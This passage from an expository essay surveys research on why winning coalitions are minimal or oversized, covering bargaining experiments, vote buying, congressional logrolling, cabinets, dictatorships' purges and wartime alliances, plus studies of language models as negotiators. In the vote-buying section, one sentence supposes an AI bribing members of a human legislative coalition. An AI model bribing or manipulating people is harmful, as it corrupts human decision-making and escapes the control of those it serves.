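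The voting rule matters more for who gets left out. Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg first compared majority rule and unanimity in committees of three. Majority committees mostly formed minimum winning coalitions and unanimity committees included everyone, as the model predicts. Unanimity committees also took longer to agree, which the model does not predict. *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg 2014) added committees of seven. The 101 Oxford students who took part played the game 15 times in changing groups, and the prize lost half its value whenever a proposal failed. To collect more data, the experimenters had every member make a proposal and vote on all the other proposals before a random draw picked the one that counted.

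| | Majority, three | Majority, seven | Unanimity, three | Unanimity, seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-round proposals that passed | 88% | 75% | 74% | 67% |
| Proposer's share, predicted | 83% | 76% | 66% | 52% |
| Proposer's share, most common | 50% | 25% | 34% | 15% |

The most common demands in the last row are equal splits or very close to them. A proposer who asks for 50 per cent in a group of three, or 25 per cent in a group of seven, is sharing equally with just enough partners to win. Most proposers who excluded others did not take a much larger share than their partners.

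In majority committees of seven, 45 per cent of proposals gave shares to exactly four people, but 42 per cent gave shares to all seven. Another 10 per cent included five, possibly to guard against an unexpected no vote. All-inclusive proposals fell from 61 per cent in the first game to 46 per cent in the last, while four-member coalitions became twice as common. In the earlier experiment with three members, minimum winning proposals rose more steeply, from about 20 per cent in the first game to about 80 per cent after six. Many people seem to start by including everyone and then learn that they don't have to.

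Unanimity committees failed more often mainly because they needed more votes. In groups of seven, 91 per cent of the votes on other people's proposals were yes. If six voters each independently said yes with that probability, all six would agree 57 per cent of the time. The actual rate was 67 per cent, because people tended to like or dislike the same proposals. Miller and Vanberg had suspected that unanimity would also make voters tougher, because a holdout has to be offered more under unanimity but can be left out under majority rule. They found some sign of this in groups of three, but voters in groups of seven were, if anything, more willing to accept a given offer under unanimity.

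Other experimenters checked whether people vote as the model assumes. Guillaume Fréchette and Emanuel Vespa varied the cost of delay, which changed the continuation values. About 90 per cent of votes fitted the rule of accepting anything at least as good as the continuation value. This is a less demanding test than it sounds, because many offers in these games are either zero or generous. In Miller and Vanberg's majority committees, people offered a positive share below an equal one accepted only about half the time, so a proposer who offered just the share the theory predicts would often have failed.

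In *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, Baranski and Morton (2021) pooled the data from every majority-rule experiment on the model through 2018. Minimum winning coalitions were the most common kind, proposers asked for more than they gave others, and most committees agreed without delay. Experience and communication both brought results closer to the stationary equilibrium. But after a proposal failed, members departed from that equilibrium by retaliating against the proposer and the people who had supported him. Baranski and Morton suggest that proposers who expect retaliation may ask for less. Members therefore do act on what happened earlier, as the any-division result requires, but their punishments have mostly not prevented minimum winning coalitions.

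### Private bids and public appeals

In theory, talking before the vote should make no difference. An outsider might promise to accept 10 when the price of a vote is 20, but the promise isn't credible, because once the proposer offers 10, the outsider does better by voting no and waiting for his 20.

In 2014, Marina Agranov and Chloe Tergiman let members of five-person majority-rule committees send any message to any subset of the others before the proposer submitted a division. Delays almost vanished, the great majority of agreements were minimum winning coalitions, and proposers got significantly more than in committees that couldn't talk. Most messages were private, and members used them to tell the proposer how little they would accept. The proposer then chose those who asked for the least. In effect, the other members bid against one another for places in the coalition. Andrzej Baranski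 and John Kagel found the same thing in committees of three.

When Agranov and Tergiman repeated the experiment under unanimity in 2019, talk had nearly the opposite effect on shares. Members mostly wrote to the whole group, and their messages were about fairness and equality. Divisions became more equal, and the delays that Miller and Vanberg had found under unanimity shrank. Members gain nothing by undercutting one another under this rule, because the proposer needs every vote.

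These results depend on talk carrying no penalty and on members having the same alternatives. In *Multilateral bargaining with subjective claims under majority vs. unanimity rule*, Merkel and Vanberg mention an earlier experiment of theirs in which members would get different amounts if talks broke down. Communication in that experiment led to more all-inclusive coalitions under majority rule. Each second of talk also raised the risk of a breakdown, and unanimity committees talked longer and broke down more often.

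### When the members earned the prize

In most of these experiments the experimenter provides the prize, but Merkel and Vanberg had members produce it. In Heidelberg, 198 students answered trivia questions for points and then played 12 bargaining games in groups of three. Each group's prize was 5 euros for every point that its members had brought to that game, and it shrank by a fifth each time a proposal failed. In the standard model, who earned what makes no difference. Under majority rule, the model predicts that the proposer keeps 73 per cent, gives 27 per cent to one partner and gives the other member nothing.

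When all three members had contributed equally, only 11 per cent of majority-rule proposals were minimum winning coalitions, compared with 66 per cent in Miller and Vanberg's first experiment, where nobody had earned the prize. Members excluded others more often as they gained experience, but the figure was still only 17 per cent in the last four games, compared with 79 per cent at the same stage of the earlier experiment. Nearly all the other proposals were equal or nearly equal splits. When contributions differed, most proposals fell between an equal split and one proportional to points, and proposers who had earned more points tended to propose splits closer to proportional.

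Among equal contributors, 91 per cent of minimum winning proposals passed, compared with 95 per cent of all-inclusive ones, so fear of losing the vote doesn't seem to explain the restraint. People apparently didn't want to take money from someone who had helped make it.

The comparison is imperfect because Merkel and Vanberg ran no committees of their own with an unearned prize, and the earlier experiment differed in the size of the prize, the cost of delay and the number of games. None of these differences seems likely to account for a fall from 66 to 11 per cent. The model can't explain why members who did exclude someone tended to pick the partner who had contributed the same share as themselves, even if he was more expensive.

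### Dividing a loss

Committees also divide losses, such as when they decide which district gets a waste plant or how much each country must cut its emissions. Kim and Lim (2019), in *Multilateral Bargaining over the Division of Losses*, show that this differs from dividing a gain by more than a change of sign. When a committee divides a gain, the proposer can keep more for himself with each member he leaves out. When it divides a loss, the best he can do is bear none of it, and he can spare other members too, provided that someone is left to bear it. He therefore loses nothing by adding those members to his coalition.

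This produces a range of stationary equilibria. The table shows some of them for five members, a gain or loss of 100, and no cost of delay.

| | Proposer | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, majority rule | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss, majority rule, most equal | 0 | −20 | −20 | −30 | −30 |
| Loss, majority rule, shared by two | 0 | 0 | 0 | −50 | −50 |
| Loss, majority rule, most unequal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
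| Loss, unanimity | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |

Theory alone doesn't determine which of the three majority-rule divisions of the loss a proposer will choose. Kim and Lim thought he might favour the most unequal one, because it wins four votes when he needs three, so it would still pass if one supporter voted no by mistake.

In an experiment in Hong Kong, 271 students bargained over how to divide a loss in committees of three and five. Each member started every game with 400 tokens, and the committee had to give up 50 tokens per member, a loss that grew by a fifth whenever a proposal failed. Under majority rule, one person in committees of three ended up with almost the entire loss. In committees of five, roughly a third of the agreements put the whole loss on one member and the other two-thirds split it between two. Nearly all of these agreements passed at the first vote. Under unanimity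 rule, committees spread the loss across everyone, with the proposer taking a slightly smaller share than the rest.

In about a third of these five-member agreements, the coalition had a surplus member whom nobody had any reason to expel. Members have an incentive to shrink a coalition when they are sharing a benefit, but that incentive can disappear when they are sharing a burden. Although these coalitions were larger, the person left out did worse than anyone does when a gain is divided.

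### When the game is hard to work out

A proposer who wants to give away as little as possible has to know which partner would accept the smallest share, and this can be hard to work out even with three players. Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, tested how much this difficulty changes behaviour. Their three-member committees used majority rule and had one, two or three rounds to agree.

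In the one-round game, if the vote failed, the proposer and one other member would get 5 per cent each and the third member would get 90. The cheap partner is obviously the one with 5. The two-round game used the same fallback shares, with 5 per cent for each round's proposer and 90 for the member who never proposed. Here the cheap partner is the member with 90, because if the game reached the second round, the new proposer would buy the first proposer's vote for 5 and leave that member out. In the three-round game, all the fallback shares were zero, and players had to reason through two future rounds. In theory, the first proposer gets at least 95 per cent of the prize in all of these games, provided the players know who will propose next.

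The results below come from experienced players at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the University of California, Irvine. The three-round figures are for games in which players knew who would propose next, and that person was not the first proposer.

| | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech: proposals with one partner | 86% | 86% | 77% |
| Caltech: of these, offers to the cheap partner | 100% | 88% | 75% |
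| Irvine: proposals with one partner | 68% | 74% | 52% |
| Irvine: of these, offers to the cheap partner | 99% | just over a third | about half |

Students at both universities exploited a weak partner when they could easily spot one. At Caltech, proposers who chose the weak partner kept an average of 77 per cent of the prize in one-round games, but only slightly more than half in three-round games. Equal splits, either between two members or among all three, rose from 22 to 52 per cent of agreements at Caltech and from 13 to 81 per cent at Irvine.

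Much of this new equality was between two partners, with the third member still getting nothing. Equal division among all three rose only from 9 to 15 per cent of agreements at Caltech, but from about 6 to 39 per cent at Irvine, so a harder game did lead to much more inclusion there.

Agranov and colleagues explain the even splits without assuming that proposers care about fairness. Suppose a proposer thinks the smallest share a partner will accept is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An offer of x then passes with probability x and leaves him 1 − x. If he expects nothing after a rejection, his expected payoff is x(1 − x), which is highest, at 0.25, when he offers half. If he instead offers a third to each of the other two, he has two chances of getting the one vote he needs but keeps only a third, so his expected payoff is 0.185. That difference is small enough that a mild preference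 for fairness could lead him to choose the three-way split.

Proposers had another reason to be generous because of how others voted. Fairness had no visible effect on votes in the simplest games, but it did in the three-round games at both universities. Given these votes, offering a single partner an equal share was close to the best a proposer could do.

### Language models as negotiators

Researchers have started to run similar games with language models in place of people. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Fuad Ali (2026) had copies of one model represent three groups, each told to get the best payoff for its group. The representatives chose from a fixed list of plans instead of dividing a sum freely. One of them picked the final plan, all three voted on it, and if the plan failed, every group got a known fallback payoff.

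The first study used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In 12 of its games, the three groups' interests conflicted, and only one of the eight plans in each game would leave all of them better off than the fallback. Ali ran each game under both voting rules and varied what the representatives could read of one another's messages in two ways, giving 24 final offers per rule. Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and each left one group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both left all three groups better off.

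Unanimity protected the minority here mostly by blocking deals. The proposing representative put the plan that helped everyone to a final vote in only two of the 24 cases, and the other representatives never suggested it in their counteroffers. Human committees under unanimity agree far more often, but the comparison isn't fair because they could divide the prize however they liked and try again after a failure, whereas the models had one final offer and only one plan that could benefit all three.

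Ali then asked whether proposers were missing such plans because they didn't see which ones could pass. This time the model was Qwen3-Next-80B, the rule was unanimity, and there were only four options, as in this example.

| Plan | Proposer | Group that made a request | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback if the vote fails | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Plan requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
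| Plan offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |

A proposer that thinks one step ahead would offer the compromise that gives it 57, because the plan worth 77 to it harms a group with a veto. The model offered the plan worth 77, the harmed group voted no, and everyone got the fallback. People in the complexity experiment had mostly responded to a hard game by offering more, but the model kept proposing more for itself than it could get. In all 60 games, the group that stood to lose had publicly requested a plan that was good for everyone.

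For each game, Ali gave two copies of the proposer the same payoffs, request and reminder that the plan needed three yes votes. One copy also saw how many groups would gain from each plan. An agreement that benefited all three groups was reached in 6 of the 60 games when the proposer didn't see these counts, and in 31 when it did. The voters never saw the counts. They approved every offer that benefited all three groups, and every other offer was vetoed by the group that stood to lose from it.

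Much of the improvement comes from how badly the proposers did without help. Two of the four options benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered one of them half the time, about as often as the proposer with the counts did. Putting the other group's request straight to a vote would have offered a mutual gain in all 60 games. The proposer may also have picked a plan marked "3" without thinking about votes. When it chose a plan that helped everyone, it took the one that gave itself more in only 14 of 31 cases.

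Both models were well behind the strongest available by November 2026, and each study used a single model for all three roles, with every payoff known. Ali tested the counts in binding votes only under unanimity. An earlier exercise with GPT-4.1 covered both voting rules and showed proposers the counts, along with advice to assume that others would vote for a gain and against a loss. With this help, proposers were 32 percentage points more likely to choose the plan that was best for themselves among those that could pass. Under majority rule, two groups may be able to pass that plan at the third's expense, so the same help could lead to more exclusion, but Ali did not put those offers to a vote.

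## Why some coalitions are larger than they need to be

In Baron and Ferejohn's model, a proposer stops at a bare majority because another vote would cost money and gain nothing. In other settings, extra votes can be worth having, such as when an opponent may try to buy off some of the coalition's members, when legislators don't know whom the next majority will leave out, or when a deal has to last through a long series of votes.

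### An opponent who bids last

*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder 1996) showed that a large coalition can be cheaper to buy than a small one. In its model, a lobby offers legislators money to vote for a new law. An opponent that wants to keep the old law sees these offers and then makes its own. Each legislator takes the better deal, and each side pays only for the votes it gets.

Suppose a lobby is buying votes to pass a law, the 101 legislators don't care about the law either way, and an opponent will spend up to W to defeat it. If the lobby buys 51 votes, the opponent has to win back only one, so the lobby must pay each of the 51 legislators as much as the opponent could offer a single person. That is W each, or 51W in all. If the lobby buys 52 votes, the opponent has to win back two, so the lobby can pay each legislator W/2, and the total falls to 26W.

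| Votes the lobby buys | Votes the opponent must win back | Price per vote | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | W | 51W |
| 52 | 2 | W/2 | 26W |
| 60 | 10 | W/10 | 6W |
| 75 | 25 | W/25 | 3W |
| 101 | 51 | W/51 | 1.98W |

The lobby pays slightly more than these amounts, so that the opponent would lose money by responding. It offers everyone the same price because the opponent would go after the cheapest votes, so paying some people more would be a waste. Riker's information effect gave leaders a reason to approach extra people when they couldn't be sure who would accept, but here the lobby buys 50 surplus votes even though it knows exactly what everyone will do.

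The legislators would prefer the small coalition, in which each member gets W instead of W/51. They have the incentive Riker described, but the lobby decides how many legislators to approach, and it wants to keep the total cost down.

When legislators dislike the law, the lobby has to compensate them as well. Let n be the number of legislators (an odd number), h the amount it takes to overcome each one's dislike, and m the number of votes that the opponent must win back. Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, give a cost formula that, for identical legislators, comes to

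((n − 1)/2 + m) × (W/m + h).

The first bracket is the number of votes bought and the second is the price of each. Raising m makes each vote cheaper to defend but adds another legislator who must be paid h. The cheapest m is close to √(W(n − 1)/(2h)), unless the lobby would run out of legislators to buy before reaching it. With 101 legislators and h equal to W, m is 7 and the coalition has 57 members. A coalition of 51 is cheapest only if h is more than 25W, so that each legislator's dislike of the law, measured in money, is more than 25 times what the opponent is willing to pay to stop it.

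Groseclose and Snyder concluded that minimal winning coalitions should be rare. In *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (2000), Banks found a mistake in one of their general conditions for a minimal majority. Groseclose and Snyder accepted this in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000) and repaired the result by assuming that the winning side doesn't bribe every member of its coalition. The calculation for identical legislators doesn't depend on the faulty condition.

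Groseclose and Snyder's result depends on the opponent acting after the lobby. They argued that defenders of the old law can usually wait for a proposal and then attack it, and that a coalition may have to hold through several sessions, which gives its opponents time to respond. The economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman objected that nothing stops the opponent from approaching legislators at the same time as the lobby. The opponent could also be a foreign government, or an AI that tries to bribe some members of a human coalition. The model also assumes that legislators care about how they vote and what they are paid, but not about whether the law passes.

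Fehrler and Schneider ran the first laboratory test of the model, in Zurich. In the main version, 82 students played in pairs, one as the lobby and the other as the opponent, and a computer played seven legislators who took the better deal. Passing the law was worth 300 points to the lobby. The table covers four situations in which the lobby should always have won.

| Value of winning to the opponent | 12 | 12 | 60 | 60 |
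|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each legislator's dislike of the law | 0.5 | 19.5 | 0.5 | 19.5 |
| Cheapest coalition in theory | 7 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Average number of bribes offered | 5.6 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| Average winning coalition when the lobby won | 5.8 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Games the lobby won | 80% | 73% | 66% | 49% |

The lobbies bought more votes than they needed, and they bought fewer when the legislators disliked the law more. In the last column, the average number of bribes is low because about a third of the lobbies offered nothing, even though winning would have been profitable. The lobbies that won built coalitions close to the predicted size.

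Lobbies offered more bribes than the theory predicts only in the second column, where they averaged nearly five although four were cheapest. But the best coalition of five costs only about 1 per cent more than the best coalition of four, so the players had little reason to notice the difference. In 36 per cent of the games that an opponent won but should have lost, it spent more than winning was worth to it.

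Another 80 students played the same game with both sides making their offers at once. Winning lobbies in these four situations still averaged between 4.9 and 5.8 votes, so large coalitions don't require an opponent who moves last. However, fewer than half of the lobbies that bribed several legislators made them all about equally expensive to win back, compared with 85 per cent or more when the opponent moved second.

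### A buyer without an opponent

A vote buyer may want surplus votes even when nobody is trying to win them back. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) assumes that voters care about whether a proposal passes, not how they personally vote.

In the simplest example, a committee of three needs two votes to pass a proposal that all three members dislike. Only the member himself knows how much he would lose if it passed, and the amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A vote buyer wants to be certain that the proposal passes. If she bribes two members, each knows that it will fail without his vote. To be sure of both, she has to pay each of them 1, the most that anyone could lose, for a total of 2.

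If she offers a bribe to all three, a member's vote matters only when exactly one of the other two votes yes. Suppose each member votes yes if his dislike is below some cutoff v. Each vote is then decisive with probability 2v(1 − v), so a member whose dislike equals v expects to lose v × 2v(1 − v) by voting yes. This loss is largest when v is 2/3, where it equals 8/27. She can therefore win over all three members by offering each slightly more than 8/27, for a total of about 0.89, less than half the cost of bribing two.

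In larger committees with simultaneous voting, the buyer bribes at least about one and a half times as many members as she needs, or everyone if the committee is too small for that. Bribing more members makes each one less likely to be decisive, so each accepts a smaller bribe. Together, the members accept less for a result they all dislike than two of them would have demanded.

### Insurance against being left out

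Scholars of the United States Congress had long noticed that bills handing out local projects often pass almost unanimously and include something for nearly every district. In *A rational choice perspective on congressional norms*, Weingast (1979) proposed that legislators choose this arrangement before they know which of them would be in a smaller majority.

There are n districts, and each has a project that is worth b to that district alone. A project costs c, which all n districts share equally. When a coalition of m members passes its own projects, every district pays mc/n, but only the m members' districts receive b. If every coalition of that size is equally likely to form, a legislator has an m/n chance of being in it, and the expected gain for his district is

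(m/n) × b − mc/n = (m/n)(b − c).

Including everyone gives each district b − c, which is more than the expected gain from any smaller coalition as long as b is greater than c. The course notes *Weingast, B. (1979), A Rational Choice Perspective on Congressional Norms* (2016) work through the case of a bare majority, in which each legislator has a slightly better than even chance of being included.

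In a legislature of 101 districts, suppose each district has a project that is worth 150 to it and costs 100, and all districts share the costs equally. If a bare majority of 51 funds only its own projects, each of its members gains a net 99.5, while each of the other 50 districts loses 50.5. A legislator who doesn't know which side he will be on can expect to gain about 25. If all 101 projects are funded, he gains 50 for certain, which is about twice as much, and no longer risks losing 50.5.

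Once the legislators know who is in the majority, they are again tempted to exclude others. Any 51 of them could cancel the other 50 members' projects and almost double their own gain. Value per member falls from 99.5 to 50 as the coalition grows from 51 to 101, so by McKelvey and Smith's argument the coalition should shrink. Weingast found that the minimum winning coalitions form the core of this game under majority rule. A rival majority would need at least one member of the existing majority, but legislators can't make side payments in this game, so that member would get 99.5 in either coalition and have no reason to switch.

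A coalition of everyone needs a rule or norm that whichever majority is in power will respect. Weingast interpreted the congressional norm of including everyone as a choice of rules that raises every legislator's expected benefit.

Legislators have reason to include everyone as insurance against being left out only if they are unsure of their future position. A party that expects to hold the majority for years has little use for this insurance. The projects also have to be worth more than they cost. In Baron and Ferejohn's game, where the prize is fixed, each of the n members can expect 1/n of it under either majority rule or unanimity, so a member would prefer to include everyone only if he disliked risk.

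If projects cost more than they are worth, the same formula implies that including everyone is worse for districts than a bare majority. If each project is worth 80 and costs 100, each district loses 20 when everyone is included, but only about 10 on average with a bare majority. A legislator would still want his own project, since his district would gain 80 and pay about 1 towards it. A norm of including everyone can therefore sustain many wasteful projects.

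### Keeping a long deal together

In Weingast's model, legislators pass all their projects together. If the projects come up in separate bills, a legislator whose own bill has passed has a reason to vote against the rest. In the example with 101 districts, each later project costs her district about 1 and brings it nothing. In a coalition of 51, the first member to get her project could defeat the other 50 projects by voting no, saving her district about 50. If the coalition had one surplus member, her vote alone could no longer defeat them.

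Carrubba and Volden (2000), in *Coalitional Politics and Logrolling in Legislative Institutions*, modelled vote trading in a legislature that chooses its own voting rule. As Louis-Sidois and Musolff describe the model, surplus members ensure that nobody can block the other members' costly bills. Carrubba and Volden found that the legislature would almost never choose a rule that guaranteed either bare majorities or coalitions of everyone. Depending on the conditions, coalitions of any size between the two could form, but they would be "minimally necessary", just large enough to sustain cooperation.

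As under Riker's principle, the members admit nobody they can do without, but here they need enough people to pass the last bill in the deal as well as the first. One surplus member also protects a coalition against only one defector, so two members who vote no together could still defeat a bill.

Some outsiders can get into a coalition by threatening to do damage. Casas and Gonzalez-Eiras (2021), in *Cooperation and Retaliation in Legislative Bargaining*, changed Baron and Ferejohn's model so that some legislators increase the prize if the coalition includes them and reduce it if it doesn't. These legislators are more likely to be in the winning coalition, which may then be larger than the minimum. But sometimes the coalition leaves them out and accepts a smaller prize.

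### Partners with similar views

Parties in government want policies as well as ministries. The political scientist Robert Axelrod argued in 1970 that parties prefer partners with whom they have little conflict of interest, and so form "connected" coalitions, made up of parties next to one another on the political spectrum.

Suppose four parties, from left to right, hold 30, 8, 25 and 37 of 100 seats. The parties with 30 and 25 seats have a majority together, but the views of the party with 8 lie between theirs. Adding it makes the coalition connected and gives it 63 seats. The small party is a surplus member, but its position in the middle means that including it need not move the government's policy far from the compromise the other two would have reached alone. Axelrod still expected parties to stop adding members once their coalition was both connected and winning.

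An interest in policy can also make a government smaller. The model in *Minority Governments, Minimal Winning Coalitions and Surplus Majorities in Parliamentary Systems* (Crombez, 1994) predicts that as the largest party gets larger and closer to the centre, governments move from oversized coalitions to minimal winning ones, and then to minority governments. A large central party is hard to replace because its opponents on the left and the right would have to agree with each other. Crombez found support for the model in eleven parliamentary democracies.

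### What governments look like

A surplus partner in a cabinet leaves fewer ministries for the other parties. Lenine's *Explaining coalitions* describes Gamson's law, the pattern that parties receive ministries in proportion to the seats they bring to the government. The economist Anna Bassi, whose work Lenine surveys, called the match almost perfect, with no sign of an extra share for the party that forms the government. In the four-party example, the surplus party with 8 of the coalition's 63 seats would take about an eighth of the ministries from its partners.

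Parties often share ministries with more partners than they need for a majority. Oversized cabinets have historically been almost as common in democracies as minimal winning ones, according to Tuttnauer's *Supersize me*, and they are the norm in Finland, Switzerland and Israel. Adding a surplus party can take away the other partners' power to bring down the government by leaving, and a prime minister may be willing to give up a few ministries for that.

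*The Parliamentary Basis of Danish Governments* (Damgaard 1969), which compares Riker's principle with Danish politics from 1901 to 1968, finds that the number of cabinets that count as minimal depends heavily on how one counts them. Minority governments were as common as majority ones, but some stayed in office because a party outside the cabinet gave them lasting support, usually in return for policy concessions. Damgaard counted the government and its supporters together as a winning coalition. Between 1945 and 1966 he found four such coalitions. Two were majority cabinets (1957–60 and 1960–64), and two were minority cabinets with outside support (1945–47 and 1953–57), which a count of cabinets alone would have missed. He found no winning coalition in the remaining years, which he took as a sign that parties want other things besides winning.

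Damgaard then measured the coalitions formed from 1906 onwards, leaving aside the all-party governments of the 1940s. Counted by seats, only four election periods produced a coalition of exactly the minimum size, and in the others the coalition had one to nine seats to spare. Counted by parties, every coalition was minimal, because it would have lost its majority if any one party had left. The count by parties is the fairer test, because Danish parties were so disciplined that a coalition couldn't drop a few spare members of parliament without losing a whole party. It is also a demanding test, because up to eight combinations can have a majority when four parties are willing to govern, and he found only two to four minimal ones after each election.

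But the coalition was not always the smallest one available. In 1968 the Social Democrats and the Radicals could have governed with 90 seats. The Radicals instead joined the Liberals and Conservatives in a larger coalition. Both coalitions were connected on the usual left-to-right ordering of the four parties, so Axelrod's condition alone doesn't explain the choice either.

Votes on bills are an even less reliable guide to who shares the gains. Danish parliaments passed most government bills unanimously or by broad agreement, even when the governing coalition was minimal. Dahm and Glazer (2012), in *How An Agenda Setter Induces Legislators to Adopt Policies They Oppose*, show how a large majority can vote for a bill that benefits hardly any of its members. In their model, the same person controls the agenda for two periods and promises rewards in the second to those who support him in the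 first. Legislators vote for his first proposal to keep their chance of a place in a minimum winning coalition in the second period. The large majorities in the House of Representatives that Hardin cited against Riker could therefore have formed even if few legislators shared the benefits.

Cabinet counts show that Riker's law is an unreliable guide to the size of governments, but they can't refute the theorem, which assumes a zero-sum game between players who care only about winning. A minimal cabinet doesn't confirm the theorem either, since two parties with similar policies may govern together without considering how many others they exclude. Damgaard quotes the political scientist E. W. Kelley, who thought that Riker's conditions would never occur in the real world without other influences, and that a precise test might therefore be impossible.

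Riker preferred evidence of what leaders do with a coalition they know is too large, and Denmark has two cases. In one, the Reform-Liberal Party held about two-thirds of the seats in the lower house in the early 1900s. Around 1905 it expelled a group of members, which left it with the smallest possible majority. Damgaard counts this as support for Riker, but the expelled members formed their own party, the Radicals, so a policy dispute may explain the split equally well.

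In the second case, all the main parties governed together during the German occupation of 1940 to 1945, and formed another all-party government after the liberation in May 1945. It lasted barely half a year. A Liberal minority government replaced it, with two supporting parties that gave it exactly the minimum majority. The size principle predicts this change once a common enemy has left, but the parties in the all-party government had also disagreed on practically every major issue, and its ministers described it as a debating society.

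## What happens to the coalition after it wins

When Denmark's all-party government broke up, the parties that left office lost only their ministries. In a dictatorship or a war, former partners can lose far more. Every member may be necessary while the enemy is still fighting, but once the enemy is gone, any majority of the winners can overpower the rest, so some partners become surplus. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to stay out of the coalition. He also has a reason not to help with a purge, since he may be purged next.

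### The fear of being next

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this fear in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). Each player has a fixed amount of power, such as the number of troops he commands. Any group with more than half of a coalition's power can expel the other members, who lose everything and never return. Those who remain share the spoils in proportion to their power. Each player therefore wants first to survive, and then to have partners with as little power as possible. Players cannot make binding promises about whom they will expel later.

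A coalition is *self-enforcing* if no subgroup is both able to expel the rest and safe from being split itself. This definition is recursive, so it can be applied by starting with the smallest coalitions. A single player is self-enforcing because there is nobody to expel him. A pair is self-enforcing only if the two are equally powerful. Otherwise, the stronger has more than half of the power and expels the weaker. A trio is self-enforcing if no member is as strong as the other two combined. Any two can expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the other.

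Suppose the players have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two can expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker. The weaker one therefore refuses to take part, and all three stay together. Any one of them is a surplus member, as in the game with 100, but unlike Butterworth's player 4, he doesn't have to bribe the others to keep him.

By the same reasoning, when there are many players of nearly equal power, only certain coalition sizes are safe. Groups of four, five or six shrink to three, which is safe. A group of seven doesn't shrink, because three of its members aren't a majority, and a group of four, five or six would itself shrink to three. Each safe size is twice the previous one plus one, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and so on. Out of 100 such players, 63 would end up ruling, 12 more than a bare majority. A group of 51 would not last, because 31 of its members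 would expel the other 20.

Raising the share of power needed to expel members can make a purge more likely. Suppose a group needs more than 60 per cent of a coalition's power to expel the rest. Player 5 has only 56 per cent of the combined power of players 4 and 5, so 5 can no longer expel 4 once the two are alone. Together they have 75 per cent of the trio's power, so they expel player 3.

### A stronger player joins

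Acemoglu and his co-authors then add a fourth player with a power of 10. The total is now 22, so a group needs more than 11 to win. This is an apex game in which the newcomer is the strong player and needs only one partner. But nobody will join him, because he is stronger than any two of the others combined and would expel his one or two partners after winning. Players 3, 4 and 5 have 12 between them and are safe with one another, so they unite and expel the strongest player.

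This alliance depends on distrust of the strong player. In the trio, player 3 gets 3/12 of the spoils, or 25 per cent. If the strong player could bind himself to give player 3 a 30 per cent share, player 3 would do better to join him, and players 4 and 5 would be too weak to resist.

If the fourth player's power is between 5 and 9, the others no longer exclude him only out of fear. With a power of 8, for example, he could form a safe trio with players 4 and 5. But those two still prefer player 3, because player 4 gets 33 per cent of the spoils when the trio's total power is 12 and only 24 per cent when it is 17. So Riker's reasoning still applies among safe coalitions, and the players choose the one with the least total power.

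Once the strong player's power exceeds 12, he has more than half of the total and can expel everyone else alone. The alliance also fails if one of its own members becomes too strong. Suppose player 5 has a power of 8 instead. Players 3 and 4 are no longer safe with him, because they have only 7 between them. The players with powers of 3, 8 and 10 can form a safe trio, and they expel player 4.

The example assumes that victory leaves the winners' relative power unchanged. If player 5 gained more than 2 units of power from the loser, he could expel both of his partners. If players 3 and 4 foresaw that, they would not be safe on either side. The example also requires the players to know one another's power exactly, and a small error can change who is safe with whom.

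*The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin 2026) surveys later research on how dictators try to survive palace coups, the breakdown of their support coalitions and mass protests. This research explains, for example, why dictators give loyalists jobs that require competence. In terms of the purge model, a capable partner is useful to a ruler but may also be strong enough to help remove him.

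### The alliances that won total wars

Riker applied the size principle to total wars, in which each side tries to remove the other from the game. If one side succeeds, the winners become a grand coalition, so he expected them to split. His three cases were the coalitions that won in 1815, 1918 and 1945.

The victors over Napoleon began to split before they had finished making peace. He abdicated in April 1814, and by the end of the year they were quarreling over the future of Poland and Saxony. In January 1815, Britain and Austria signed a secret defensive treaty with France against their allies Prussia and Russia. When Napoleon returned from exile in March, the four allies renewed their alliance within weeks. Both the quarrel and the reconciliation fit the idea that a common enemy had held the coalition together.

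After the First World War, the United States Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, and a promised Anglo-American guarantee of French security lapsed. In 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr over British objections. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union were open rivals within about two years. By 1955 each had recruited a German state into its own alliance, though they had defeated Germany together.

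The Concert of Europe is the main evidence against Riker. After 1815 the great powers consulted one another on major disputes, and in 1818 they admitted France. This was close to a grand coalition of the great powers, and none of them fought another until the Crimean War of 1853–56. In *From Balance to Concert* (1985), the political scientist Robert Jervis examined the aftermath of the same three wars and found a concert after each. He dated the first from 1815 to 1854, though in a weaker form after 1822, and judged that the other two lasted about a year each. He argued that a great war against a state seeking dominance leaves the winners more willing to cooperate, partly because they fear another war. The game is then no longer zero-sum, because they can all gain from peace.

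Jervis's dates support Riker's claim that such coalitions don't last, but three cases aren't enough to show why. The Soviet Union and its Western allies had been hostile to each other long before 1941, and they would have had plenty to quarrel about even if neither side had cared how many countries shared the spoils. The Western part of the 1945 coalition stayed together, although it had a new opponent.

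All three coalitions formed and won, even though their members had reason to expect trouble afterwards. In the purge model, a player loses as much when his partners expel him as when the enemy defeats him. The allies of 1815, 1918 and 1945 risked much less from one another than from the enemy, so allying was worthwhile even if they quarrelled later. But a list of winning coalitions leaves out the alliances that mistrust prevented or broke up. Five coalitions against revolutionary and Napoleonic France had failed before the sixth won, and their members had repeatedly made separate peaces.

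### When partners can bind themselves

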